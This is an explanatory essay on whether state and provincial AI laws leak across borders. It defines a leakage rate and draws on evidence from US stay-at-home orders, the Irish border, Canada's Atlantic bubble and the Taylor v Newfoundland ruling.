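# Do State, National and Provincial AI Laws Leak Across Borders? Evidence from Pandemic Rules, Privacy Laws and Recent AI Laws

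## What it means for an AI rule to leak across a border

Subnational AI laws are rules on artificial intelligence made by a state or province within a larger country. Most local rules cover things inside the state's borders. A restaurant's kitchen, cook and diners are all in one place, and a state inspector who finds rats can close it. A chatbot used in the same state may come from a company in a second state, run on servers in a third and serve customers anywhere with a telephone signal. State officials can easily reach the customers in their own state, but reaching the company and its servers is harder.

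A spillover is any effect of one jurisdiction's rule on people or firms in another, good or bad. Leakage is a spillover in which a harm, or the activity that causes it, escapes a rule by crossing a border. The more a local AI law leaks, the less it achieves, so the extent of leakage matters to the dispute over whether states should write such laws.

### Who writes the rules, and how many there are

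In the United States, state legislatures make most AI rules, but governors also issue orders and attorneys general draft detailed regulations. Cities make rules too. According to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026), New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles banned students from using AI on school devices. In Canada, the provinces make their own rules, and their tribunals apply older law to new products. A British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. EU member states are countries, but they also legislate inside a larger common market, so they face much the same problem as states and provinces.

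State lawmakers introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' current tally, reported in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by the commercial legislation tracking firm MultiState, counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024. For 2025 it counted 1,208, of which 145 became law.

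Each organisation uses its own definition of an AI law, so the counts of 145 and 280 do not show a doubling in one year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) uses a count by a research center at New York University, which puts the 2025 total at 159. By that count, states had passed 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 they had passed by the same date in 2025. The number of states with a new AI law had also fallen, from 39 to 29, though ten legislatures that had not yet passed one were still in session.

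Most of these laws require little of AI companies. MultiState's broad definition includes study committees, driverless cars and facial recognition. *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (MultiState, 2025) reports that only 26 of the 136 laws the firm had logged by November 2025 placed a mandate on a private developer (a company that builds an AI system) or deployer (a business that uses one). The other 110 dealt with government use of AI or with deepfakes, or contained no mandate. A deepfake ban could leak across a border but a study committee could not, so the number of laws that matter here is above 26 and far below 136.

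### Four outcomes of a local rule

Sometimes a rule limits harm where it applies without pushing it across the border. Utah requires businesses that use AI in giving legal, financial or health advice to tell their clients, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), but the law does not regulate the AI's developers. An accountant in Salt Lake City with local clients would struggle to avoid the rule by moving the conversation to Nevada. Rules on how landlords, hospitals and local employers use AI are similarly hard to avoid, since the people who must obey them are near the people they protect.

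In other cases, the harm or the activity behind it moves across the border. If one state requires its banks to check callers for cloned voices, fraudsters who lose money there may start calling people in the next state. A company may also move a risky trial or an office to a place with looser rules.

A company may also extend a law's protections to people the law does not cover, as Microsoft did with the main rights in California's privacy law. When firms apply a state law's requirements across the country without being obliged to, the law has de facto national reach. The economics of AI make this fairly likely for rules about the underlying models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that a large model costs a lot to develop but little to serve to each additional customer, and that developers build many products on the same model. Training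 a separate model for each state would lose those savings. Changing what a finished product shows users in one state is much cheaper. A firm can also withdraw the product there by geoblocking, which means withholding or changing an online service according to where the user appears to be.

Finally, outsiders may face higher prices, a delayed product, or the loss of a feature that a company drops everywhere because one state objects to it, even though they had no vote on the rule. Industry groups make this complaint about the patchwork of differing state rules that apply to one product sold nationally. Engine, which lobbies for startups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, makes the same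 case for a trade association of large technology firms, adding that definitions and enforcement standards also differ.

Both groups speak for companies that would have to pay. Two laws can also differ without conflicting, because a firm can often satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the predicted chaos had not arrived. Most states had regulated particular uses of AI, and the few bills aimed at developers asked mainly for transparency. Since then, Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating the most capable models. Its requirements resemble theirs, except that it also requires a yearly outside audit.

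One rule can have several of these effects at once. The bank in the example might install its voice check in all its branches, in every state, and raise its fees to pay for it, while the fraudsters turn to other banks' customers.

### The leakage rate

To compare cases it helps to have a number. Climate economists already use one for carbon taxes, which can push factories and their emissions abroad, and the same ratio serves here:

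L = (rise in harm outside) / (fall in harm inside)

Suppose a rule prevents 100 cases of some harm at home, but 30 cases reappear next door. The leakage rate L is 30/100 = 0.3, and the net gain is 100 − 30 = 70 cases. In general, if the rule prevents D cases at home, the net gain is D × (1 − L). At L = 0 no harm leaks, at L = 1 the rule only relocates the harm, and above 1 it increases total harm, which could happen if the activity moved to a place with weaker hospitals or less watchful police.

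The rate can also be negative. Suppose the same rule prevents 100 cases at home, and firms extend the protection to neighbouring jurisdictions, which then see 20 fewer cases. The change outside is −20, so L = −0.2 and the net gain is 120 cases.

Suppose a rule costs $1 million and prevents 100 cases inside the state. A legislature that considers only its own residents will see a cost of $10,000 per case, whatever happens elsewhere. For the country as a whole, the cost per case is about $14,300 if L = 0.3, because 30 cases move to other states, and about $8,300 if L = −0.2, because the rule prevents another 20 there. Such a legislature will overvalue leaky rules and pass too few rules whose benefits spread.

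Leakage is hard to measure. The rise in harm elsewhere and the fall at home must both be measured against what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes directly. The cases must also be similarly serious, or the count would treat one suicide as equal to one misleading advertisement. Thirty extra cases in a neighboring state may be visible in the statistics, but 30 spread over the other 49 states average fewer than one each. Online harms are more likely to spread thinly, so a study that finds no leakage from an AI law may simply have been unable to detect it.

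The leakage rate, L, also leaves out higher prices for outsiders, because it counts only the kind of harm that the rule targets. It leaves out evasion by the state's own residents too. If they keep using a forbidden service from abroad, their injuries still happen at home, so the rule might prevent 60 cases instead of 100 even though L is zero. A rule can therefore have a low leakage rate and still not work very well.

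### Laboratories and the case for the center

The best-known argument for letting states set their own policies comes from US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. He dissented in 1932 when the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. A state, he wrote, may serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". People usually remember the laboratory but forget the condition that other states not be put at risk. The ice law met that condition easily because ice was heavy and melted, so plants sold it mostly near home. It is unclear whether state laws on AI services can meet it.

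Part of the argument still holds, because states do copy one another. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots (programs that simulate a friend or partner) in 2025, and Brennen found that most of the 14 such laws enacted in the first half of 2026 build on those two. But copying shows only that legislators read each other's statutes. A full experiment also needs a result, and Colorado, which passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024, rewrote it before it took effect.

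Leakage also makes a law's effect harder to measure. A state that wants to learn from its neighbour's law will naturally compare the place that has the rule with a place that lacks it. In the example with L = 0.3, cases fall by 100 on one side of the border and rise by 30 on the other. If the two places are of equal size, the comparison suggests that the rule prevented 130 cases, nearly double the true net gain of 70. The more a rule also reduces cases across the border, the smaller its effect looks in this comparison. With L = −0.2, cases fall by 100 and by 20, so the comparison suggests 80 prevented cases when the true total is 120.

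The economist Wallace Oates made the opposing argument in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem holds that, because tastes differ, local provision of a public service is at least as good as a uniform level, provided that the service affects only local people and the central government could not supply it more cheaply. For example, two states of equal size might set a rule's strictness on a scale from 0 to 10. Residents of one want 8, residents of the other want 2, and their dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the rule and what they want. A uniform rule at 5 leaves each state three points away, for a total loss of 9 + 9 = 18. Separate rules at 8 and 2 reduce that loss to zero.

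When effects cross the border, however, each state's choice also affects the other, and neither has a reason to take that into account. In this example, local rules remain the better arrangement until the damage they do across the border exceeds 18, so the size of the leak matters more than its existence.

Fu and Phillips-Robins apply this reasoning to AI. In the economic theory they draw on, the right regulator is the most local government that can manage the issue and that bears the full effects of its own policy. They leave mortgage software and self-driving cars largely to the states, and they see the strongest case for federal rules on developing the models themselves. One of their precedents is air travel, where Congress created a single aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that had been flying under separate rules. Federal rules can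 also allow exceptions. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, it let only California seek a waiver, and carmakers found that they could cope with two standards.

Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, doubts that efficiency is the right test. He notes that the US Constitution doesn't require it of states protecting their residents' health and safety. A national policy also needs agreement on its purpose, and he thinks the country is nowhere close to that. His point weakens the use of Oates in the current debate, because Oates compared local rules with an existing central rule. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, described a Congress that had stalled on AI while the states went ahead. While that lasts, the alternative to a leaky state law is no law, so any leakage below L = 1 still reduces the harm. If Congress displaces state law, which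 lawyers call preemption, the calculation depends on what Congress puts in its place.

### Why pandemic rules are a useful comparison

There is little direct evidence on leakage from AI laws, because the laws are recent and few of the harms they address are officially counted. Pandemic rules are easier to study. In the spring of 2020, dozens of governments within larger countries issued COVID-19 rules on the same subject within weeks of each other, each with known start and end dates, while some of their neighbours issued none. Health departments published daily cases and deaths by county, and mobile phone data showed where people travelled. Researchers could therefore look for changes across the border soon after a rule began.

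Pandemic rules are an imperfect comparison for AI rules. Pandemic leakage should be easier to see, because a virus travels with a human body and reaches the next county before the next continent, while a chatbot reaches every county at once. A government can also at least try to stop a virus at a bridge or an airport. But each case that escapes should do more harm in a pandemic, because one exported infection causes others, whereas a biased hiring decision in Ohio does not cause a second one in Indiana.

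### What to ask of each case

Four questions make cases as different as a curfew and a privacy law comparable.

1. What crosses the border? It may be the harm itself, the people who seek out a forbidden service, the company, or a protection that travels with the product.
2. In which direction does it go? Harm can flow out of the regulated place to its neighbours, and it can flow in from places without the rule.
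3. Can anyone close the border? A government can put police on a road. For an online service it has to rely on the company to check where its users are, and on the users not to disguise it.
4. Who bears the cost? Totals can hide a good deal here. Take the rule with L = 0.3 again, and let the state that passed it have 10 million people and its neighbour 1 million. The first state is spared one case for every 100,000 residents, and the second takes on three for every 100,000. The two together are 70 cases better off, but the people of the smaller state had no vote on the rule and are worse off than before.

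## Stay-at-home orders in the American states

In the United States, the states are mainly responsible for public health, and in the spring of 2020 each state decided when to close and when to reopen. Between March 19 and April 7, 39 states told residents to stay at home except for permitted activities, according to *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state* (Feyman, Bor and colleagues, 2020). Many counties acted before their states did, and several states never issued a general order. Reopening began in late April and continued into early June.

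Economists call the stay-at-home orders a natural experiment, because similar places had different rules at the same time, as they would in a randomized trial. But the orders were not assigned at random, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

### Comparing changes instead of places

New infections slowed after states issued their orders, but they also slowed in places without orders, because people there were responding to the same news. Researchers usually separate the effect of the orders from the effect of the news with difference-in-differences. They take the change over time in places with a rule, subtract the change over the same dates in places without one, and attribute the remainder to the rule.

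Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities*, applied this to infections. The 209 counties whose orders began on March 23 reported about 14 times as many new cases in the week ending that day as in the week before. Three weeks later, that ratio had fallen to about 1.5. In the 386 counties that never issued an order, it fell from about 4.5 to 1.7 over the same dates. On the logarithmic scale that Fowler and colleagues used, growth slowed by 2.22 in the counties with orders and by 0.96 in the others. The difference, 1.26, is the estimated effect of the March 23 orders. For the 324 counties whose orders began a week later, the same calculation gives an effect of only 0.02.

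Across all dates, Fowler and colleagues found that stay-at-home orders were associated with 30% fewer weekly cases after one week, 40% fewer after two and 49% fewer after three. Other local measures, such as school closures, often came within days of an order, so these figures reflect all these measures combined.

One of the method's two assumptions is parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, both groups would have kept changing in step. Bilinski and Feng call this assumption "untestable" in their teaching slides, *Difference-in-differences (DiD) for infectious disease outcomes*, since nobody can observe how places with orders would have fared without them. The assumption is especially doubtful for the March 23 counties. Their cases were growing much faster to begin with, so growth had further to fall, and officials issue orders in response to frightening outbreaks.

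Epidemics make the parallel-trends assumption harder to satisfy. Suppose one county has 100 cases and another has 1,000, and both double every week. Their growth rates match, but the gap between them widens from 900 cases to 1,800 in a week, so their trends are parallel on a logarithmic scale but not in case counts. Statisticians were still working out how to use the method for infectious disease years later, including Feng and Bilinski in *Parallel Trends in an Unparalleled Pandemic* (2024).

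The other assumption is that a rule has no effect on the places used for comparison. Any spillover violates this assumption. Leakage makes a rule look more effective than it was, and a benefit to neighbours makes it look less effective. Fowler and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect of the orders, because the orders may also have influenced people in counties without one. Most studies treat such spillovers as a nuisance, but a study of leakage has to measure them.

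### Friends in other states

Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, measured spillovers between states directly. They followed 2,502 counties from March 1 to April 18, 2020, using location records from over 27 million phones supplied by Facebook and, separately, 22 million from the data company SafeGraph. They tracked the share of phones that left home each day and the number of places each phone visited. They studied movement rather than infections because the orders targeted movement and early health data were poor.

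For every county they worked out two kinds of connection to the rest of the country. Phone records from January and February showed where its visitors came from, and Facebook friendships showed where its residents' friends lived. Their formula was roughly this:

movement = a × (own order) + b × (orders where visitors live) + c × (orders where friends live) + weather, county and date effects

With b and c left out, an order appeared to reduce the number of places visited by 6.0%. With visitors' home counties included, the order's own effect fell to 4.0%, and orders in half of those counties reduced visits by another 2.3%. When Holtz and colleagues added friendships and counted only connections that crossed state lines, they estimated that orders in all the other states together reduced the number of places visited by 13% and the share of phones leaving home by 9.1%. They calculated that orders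 in 36% of the states to which a state is connected reduced movement as much as the state's own order did.

That 36%, which they round to one third, is the ratio of two estimated effects. In the formula, each additional state adds the same amount, so 36% isn't a threshold at which behaviour suddenly changed.

Some of these connections were between distant states. New York's order affected movement in Florida more than any other state's order did. Holtz and colleagues used the weather to test whether people were copying their friends. Rain in a distant county keeps people there at home, whatever the rules are where their friends live. If friends in a dry county then go out less too, imitation is a good explanation. They found that when people in connected counties visited 3.0% fewer places, residents of the county itself visited 5.6% fewer. After they accounted for friends' behaviour, the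 orders in friends' counties had little further effect, so the orders influenced people in other counties mainly by changing what their friends did.

I trust the direction of this result more than its size. If every 1% fall among friends produced a fall of nearly 2%, a small drop would keep growing until nobody left home. Holtz and colleagues admit that the estimate may seem extreme and attribute it to extraordinary circumstances. It seems more likely that the weather method also picked up something else, such as regional influences that affected connected places at the same time.

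### What states lose by acting alone

Holtz and colleagues then built a small model of two states that each want a certain cut in movement. Part of the cut comes from a state's own strictness and part from its neighbour's. Each state pays a penalty for missing its target and a cost for being strict:

miss = target cut − own strictness − z × neighbour's strictness

total cost = miss² + c × own strictness

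z is the size of the spillover and c is the burden of one unit of strictness. In a made-up example, both states want a cut of 15, c is 18 and z is one half.

A state acting alone keeps tightening until the burden of another unit of strictness outweighs the benefit. It stops when it misses its target by 9, because one more unit would then lower the squared miss by about 2 × 9 = 18, which equals the burden that unit adds. Both states end up at a strictness of 4, because 4 plus half of 4 gives a cut of 6, which is 9 short of the target of 15. Each state's total loss is 81 from the squared miss plus 72 from the burden of strictness, or 153.

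A planner who cares about both states would also count the benefit to the neighbour, which each unit of strictness brings half a unit closer to its target. The planner would therefore tighten until the miss is 6, which takes a strictness of 6 in each state. Each state's total cost is then 36 + 108 = 144. Holtz and colleagues call the difference of 9 the "loss from anarchy". For two states together it equals (c²/2) × (z/(1+z))², so it is zero without spillovers and grows with both z and c.

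Spillover widens the difference in strictness between states that want different things. If one state wants a cut of 16.5 and the other 13.5, they would choose a strictness of 7.5 and 4.5 with no spillover between them. With a spillover (z) of one half, they choose 7 and 1. The second state relaxes because its more cautious neighbour has already done most of what it wanted.

Holtz and colleagues report that states can be up to 69% worse off without coordination. That figure is the most extreme case. It uses the largest spillover they found between any state and its most influential partner, 0.83, and assumes that strictness is extremely burdensome, which makes the proportional loss equal to the square of the spillover. The median spillover was 0.42, which gives a loss of about 18%. A group of many states would lose more than a pair. However, the model leaves out the spread of the virus, and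 its spillovers can only help other states. States in the model close too little because some of the benefit goes to outsiders. The model doesn't include people crossing state lines to visit open bars.

### Trips across the state line

That second kind of spillover appears in a follow-up study, *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021), which extended the data into the reopening period and also measured travel between counties in different states.

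The study found that a state's own closure cut movement by 3 to 4%, while closures in all the other states cut it by a further 8 to 14%. A state's own reopening raised movement by 2 to 3%, and reopening everywhere else raised it by 12 to 21%. Residents of a state that kept its order in place might therefore have gone out more because their friends elsewhere were doing so.

Travel moved the other way. When a county was under a stay-at-home order and a county less than 100 kilometres away in another state had reopened, trips from the closed county to the open one rose by 12 to 16%. Where the nearby county had only the milder restrictions of the early weeks, such trips rose by about 29%. The paper's summary combines these results into a range of 12 to 29%. Trips to distant reopened counties rose by 4 to 5%, and trips to distant counties with milder restrictions fell. The earlier study by Holtz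 and colleagues, which averaged over county pairs in the first weeks, had found a rise of only 0.55%.

A state's closure thus protected other states by encouraging their residents to stay at home, but it also weakened that protection by leading some of the closed state's residents to cross the border.

The 12 to 29% rise in cross-border travel applies to a small base. If residents of a border county make 5 of every 100 trips into the next state, the rise adds 0.6 to 1.5 trips while the order removes 3 or 4, a leakage rate of roughly 0.15 to 0.5. Far from any border, the rate would be near zero. The effect of imitation, taken at face value, is much larger. The average state must send out roughly as much of this effect as it receives from all the others, so an order would remove about three times as much movement outside the state as inside it, a leakage rate of around −3. That is hard to believe.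 Trips are also a poor unit for measuring leakage, because an evening in a crowded bar across the border can spread more infection than several cancelled walks would have.

Zhao and colleagues controlled for weather, cases, deaths and unemployment, but they write that they probably can't clearly prove causation with these data. People in connected states are similar and may have reacted to the same events in the same week, which the formula would count as one state influencing another.

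### What the 61.2% figure measures

*Quantifying the spatial spillover effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on pandemic risk* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that spillovers "explain" 61.2% of national confirmed cases, with an interval of 52.8 to 84.4%. This does not mean that another state's policy caused three in five of those cases.

Wang and colleagues used data on weekly movement inside 48 states and Washington, D.C., from January 6 to August 2, 2020, and on the strictness of seven kinds of rule, from school closures to stay-at-home orders. They estimated how movement in each state responded to its own rules and to those of the eight states with which it exchanged the most travellers. They then put the estimated fall in movement into a standard epidemic model, in which people pass from susceptible to exposed to infected to removed. In the model, a 30% fall in movement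 reduced the rate of transmission by 30%.

They then ran the epidemic under different assumptions. One run had no change in movement, one had only the effect of each state's own rules, one had only the spillovers, and one had everything. The share they credit to spillovers is

(cases with no change − cases with spillovers only) / (cases with no change − cases with everything)

Suppose the epidemic would have reached 10 million cases with no change in movement, but reached 5 million with everything included. Changes in movement then prevented 5 million cases. The spillovers alone would have prevented 61.2% of that number, or about 3.1 million, and the states' own rules alone would have prevented 27.2%, or about 1.4 million. The 61.2% therefore describes a benefit, as a share of the cases avoided. It doesn't measure how many infections crossed a state line.

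This result can't show leakage either, because Wang and colleagues held travel between states constant in all of these runs. It would not reflect a resident of a closed state driving to an open one.

The figure also depends heavily on one estimate of how closely movement in connected states rose and fell together. In this type of model, that estimate sets the ratio of spillovers to direct effects for all seven rules. Fear spreading through a region would raise it, just as imitation would. Wang and colleagues got similar results from a more flexible version of the model, which is some reassurance, though regional fear could bias that version too.

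Their simulations suggest that national cases would have been about 35% lower if the nine states with the most internal movement, including New York and Illinois, had imposed the strictest possible stay-at-home orders. The interval around that estimate runs from 2 to 44%, however, so the gain might have been very small. Imposing such orders in every state would have done only somewhat better in the simulations. Under such a coordinated policy, people in the nine states would have borne the burden of restrictions that benefited the whole country.

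### How much the orders did at all

Researchers have to separate the effect of the orders from the effect of people's own caution. Feyman and colleagues used Google location data from the few days before and after each state's order. Movement had already fallen by 25.6 percentage points before the average order took effect, and the order reduced it by another 12. The effect ranged from a drop of 35 points in Rhode Island to a rise of almost 11 in Tennessee, where local orders already covered half the state. Orders had larger effects in richer and more densely populated states and in those where Donald Trump had received fewer votes in 2016.

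Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) made the comparison most relevant to borders in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*. They counted customer visits to 2.25 million businesses from March 1 to May 16, 2020, and compared businesses within the same commuting zone, a cluster of counties that share a local economy. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the Mississippi in Iowa, were not. In other zones, both sides issued orders, but on different dates. Illinois ordered its residents home on March 20, and Wisconsin did so the following week.

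Visits to businesses fell by about 60 percentage points, but comparisons within commuting zones attributed only 7 points of that to the orders. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute most of the fall to them. The estimate was nearly the same whether one side of the border never closed or the two sides closed at different times. Visits fell more where more local people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones, both of which suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Business rose by about 5% when governments lifted their orders, roughly reversing the 8% fall when they imposed them.

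Goolsbee and Syverson also looked for leakage. They reasoned that if people in Memphis were driving to Arkansas for haircuts, the average distance customers travelled should have risen when the orders began. It did not, which is useful evidence against a large leak, but the test is weak in two ways. They measured how far each shop's customers had come, so people who escaped an order would have lengthened the average only at shops on the open side of the border. And in a place like the Quad Cities, the trip across the river is short anyway.

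The study did find a great deal of displacement inside the regulated places. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27%. Orders against "non-essential" businesses similarly shifted customers to "essential" ones. People mostly got around the rules by going to a different kind of shop, which a study of only cross-border visits would have missed.

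The figure of 7 points could overstate or understate the effect of an order. Goolsbee and Syverson treat it as an upper limit, because any shopping across the border would exaggerate the effect. But if people in Davenport stayed at home partly because Moline had closed, the difference between the two sides would understate the effect of the Illinois order. The large effects of other states' closures in Zhao and colleagues may reflect this imitation, or they may reflect shared fear. The studies agree much more closely about a state's own order, which reduced movement, but by far less than the total fall.

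### Who counts as a neighbour

Work from 2026 helps explain why the dispute is still hard to settle. *When Treatments Spill Over* (2026) uses a newer statistical method to estimate how state pandemic rules affected county case rates, allowing for the rules in adjacent counties. In the most common sequences of policy, a county's own rules and its neighbours' rules were closely aligned. This is expected when states make the rules, since a county in the middle of Kansas has only Kansas counties around it. Only counties near a state line can have neighbours under a different state government, so the evidence on spillovers comes from far fewer counties than the thousands in these datasets.

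Estimated policy effects can also depend on which places a study treats as connected. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) examines city policies such as congestion pricing and Boston's Open Streets. Congestion pricing appeared to reduce activity when the analysis defined exposure by distance, but the results ranged from no net change to substantial increases when it defined exposure by where people actually travelled. The distance-based estimate also changed sign depending on how far away the comparison areas were.

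The pandemic studies face the same choice of where to look for spillovers, and it matters more for AI rules. The extra trips in 2020 were mainly to places within about an hour's drive, so distance was a fair guide to where a closure might leak. Imitation, however, followed friendships over longer distances, such as from New York to Florida. Chatbot use doesn't depend on driving distance, so a researcher who looked for the effects of Illinois's AI law only in Iowa and Wisconsin would probably be looking in the wrong place.

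## Pandemic borders in Ireland, Canada and Europe

The American studies mostly tracked phones, and trips across state lines are only a rough guide to infections. On the island of Ireland, researchers could count confirmed cases beside an open border. In Canada, some provinces and territories closed their borders to other Canadians, and their experience helps show when closing a border inside a country can work.

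### An open border in Ireland

The Republic of Ireland shares an island with Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom but has its own powers over health. People travel freely between the two, and many live on one side and work or shop on the other. Both governments locked down in spring 2020 and eased restrictions over the summer. When cases rose again in August and September, the Republic acted sooner and had a fairly modest second wave. Officials in Belfast put coordination with London ahead of coordination with Dublin, and Northern Ireland's infection rate became one of the highest in the world.

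*Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* (Ahmed, May and colleagues, 2021) compares confirmed cases in the Republic's five border counties with those in its other 21 over the first year of the pandemic. The border region had 60.4 cases per 1,000 people, compared with 47.8 in the country as a whole. The border counties had between 15.7 and 19.5 extra cases per 1,000, depending on which other differences the analysis adjusted for, such as population density, age and social class.

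Border counties might have had more cases for reasons unrelated to Northern Ireland. To guard against this, Ahmed and colleagues used the latitude of each county's main town as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. They used latitude to predict whether a county lay on the border, then related case rates to that prediction instead of to the border itself. This gave an estimate of between 18.5 and 21.0 extra cases per 1,000.

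The five counties have 457,682 residents, so 15.7 extra cases per 1,000 comes to 7,186 cases and 21.0 comes to 9,611. That is 26 to 35% of all cases in the border counties, but only 3 to 4% of cases in the Republic.

The range from 7,186 to 9,611 reflects only the choice of method. The 95% confidence interval around the highest estimate is 8.4 to 33.6 extra cases per 1,000, or about 3,800 to 15,400 cases. The interval is wide because there are only 26 counties to compare, and one of the five on the border, Leitrim, had few cases. Latitude is also a weak safeguard, because any other cause of infection that was more common in the north would still look like an effect of the border.

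Ahmed and colleagues could not trace the extra cases to a particular decision in Belfast either. Northern Ireland is twice as densely populated as the Republic, and a variant that emerged in England drove most of the third wave in both places. Some infections would probably have crossed the border whatever rules Belfast had chosen. The estimate is also too low because it leaves out any spread beyond the border counties and doesn't account for the extra restrictions Dublin placed on those counties in October 2020, which probably reduced their cases.

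The spillover was probably large near the border and small for the country. It also spread into the place with stricter rules, so people in Monaghan and Louth suffered some of the harm from decisions made by a government they had not elected. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that governments need to coordinate more with those across their border than with those that share their capital city. They add that a single policy on international travel for the whole island would have done more, but that most people consider it politically impossible.

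### How the Atlantic bubble worked

*Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* (Reddy, Mithani and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least eight provinces and territories had some kind of border checkpoint by early April 2020. Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia did not restrict travel from other provinces, while Quebec put checkpoints between Gatineau and Ottawa, which are practically one city. The four Atlantic provinces (New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island, Nova Scotia, and Newfoundland and Labrador) told people arriving to isolate for 14 days.

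From May 4, Newfoundland and Labrador went further and admitted only its own residents, workers without symptoms, and people its chief medical officer had approved in advance. The province was well placed to enforce this because about 92% of its 520,000 people live on the island of Newfoundland and three-quarters of travellers arrive by air.

On July 3, the four provinces formed the "Atlantic bubble", which let their residents travel among them without quarantine. According to *The federal government and Canada's COVID-19 responses* (Allin, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2021), people from the rest of Canada could enter only in extraordinary circumstances. They had to provide a quarantine plan before they came and then quarantine for 14 days, long enough that most infected people would no longer be infectious when it ended.

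Allin and colleagues call the bubble the most successful of Canada's domestic travel restrictions. They contrast it with the country's international border, where the federal government also required 14 days of quarantine but rarely checked that travellers complied. By late January 2021, officials had followed up on only about 2.4% of the travellers who had to quarantine, and had issued 141 fines. About 74% of international travellers were exempt as essential workers. The comparison makes the bubble look somewhat more effective than it was, because its members had very few cases when they formed it.

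### What reopening might have done

Linka, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Is it safe to lift COVID-19 travel bans?*, tried to predict what would happen if Newfoundland and Labrador reopened. In early July, the province had gone 36 days without a new case. They modelled each Canadian province and territory and each US state separately with a standard epidemic model, and linked these models to Newfoundland using pre-pandemic air passenger numbers.

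At the infection rates of July 1, full reopening would have brought in one infected traveller about every two days, around 60% of them from Florida. Linka and colleagues calculated how long it would then take for cases to reach 520, or 0.1% of the population. Each row below gives two figures, one for an average of 1.35 new infections per infected person and one for 1.16.

| Who may fly in | Travellers who keep to quarantine | Days until 520 cases |
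|---|---|---|
| Anyone in North America | None | 37 or 38 |
| Anyone in North America | Half | 44 or 46 |
| Anyone in North America | 95% | 77 or 89 |
| Canadians only | None | 95 or 123 |
| Atlantic provinces only | None | 99 or 128 |

Halving the number of travellers who broke quarantine delayed the outbreak by only about a week, and halving the number again delayed it by about eight more days. Once the virus is spreading locally, the number of infected arrivals mainly determines when the outbreak starts. Linka and colleagues concluded that keeping out flights from outside Canada would work better than admitting everyone and quarantining 95% of them.

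The ranking is more believable than the dates. A province without cases has no measurable rate of spread, so Linka and colleagues borrowed averages from Canada and North America. They also assumed that sick people fly as often as healthy ones, and that air traffic would return to normal. In the last row, the model produces an outbreak even though the other Atlantic provinces had almost no infections, because its equations allow a small fraction of an infected person to start one. In reality, infected travellers arrive in whole numbers, and some infect nobody.

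A travel ban may also move some infections instead of preventing them, because an infected person kept out of St. John's can still infect people in Toronto. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it was probably minor, since Canada was reporting about 311 new cases a day in early July. One more infected person adds little to an existing epidemic but can start a new one in a province that has none.

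### The courts and the entry ban

Kimberley Taylor grew up in St. John's and lived in Halifax, Nova Scotia. When her mother died suddenly on May 5, 2020, she asked to enter Newfoundland and arranged to isolate for 14 days and hold the burial afterwards. The province refused on May 8 without giving reasons, but relented on May 16. She and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Factum* (2024), a brief for the Supreme Court of Canada, argued that a less drastic rule would have been enough, either 14 days of self-isolation or a ban limited to tourism and similar travel. The trial judge had rejected the self-isolation alternative in September 2020. He found that the province's travel ban breached Taylor's rights but was justified, and he wrote that self-isolation, testing and contact tracing were "not a reasonable substitute", according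 to the Canadian broadcaster CKOM.

The evidence on this point is weaker than the ruling suggests. The province's last documented case of community transmission was in mid-April, when it already required travellers to isolate but had not yet banned them. That supports Taylor's argument, although other restrictions were in force and few people were travelling. The simulations by Linka and colleagues appear to support the judge, because even 95% compliance with quarantine only delayed an outbreak. But they assume open travel from the United States, which the federal government had already restricted. The relevant comparison is between banning other Canadians and quarantining them, and Linka and colleagues did not simulate quarantine for Canadian travellers alone.

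The province had lifted its restrictions by 2022, and its Court of Appeal declined to decide the case because the question no longer had practical effect. The Supreme Court of Canada took it up anyway and ruled on February 13, 2026. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2026), the majority found the ban reasonable given the rising cases, the deaths and the limited scientific certainty of the early pandemic. All nine judges agreed that the ban breached the mobility rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that the province had justified the breach. They disagreed only about which part of the Charter protects travel between provinces.

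The judgment doesn't give provinces a general power to close their borders. BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026) concludes that courts will generally reject travel bans unless they are part of a comprehensive response to a crisis. The majority declined to add a "precautionary principle", under which courts would defer to governments acting against serious threats under scientific uncertainty, because the ordinary test already allows for that. According to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), the majority also worried that without a right to travel the country might break up into "a number of enclaves".

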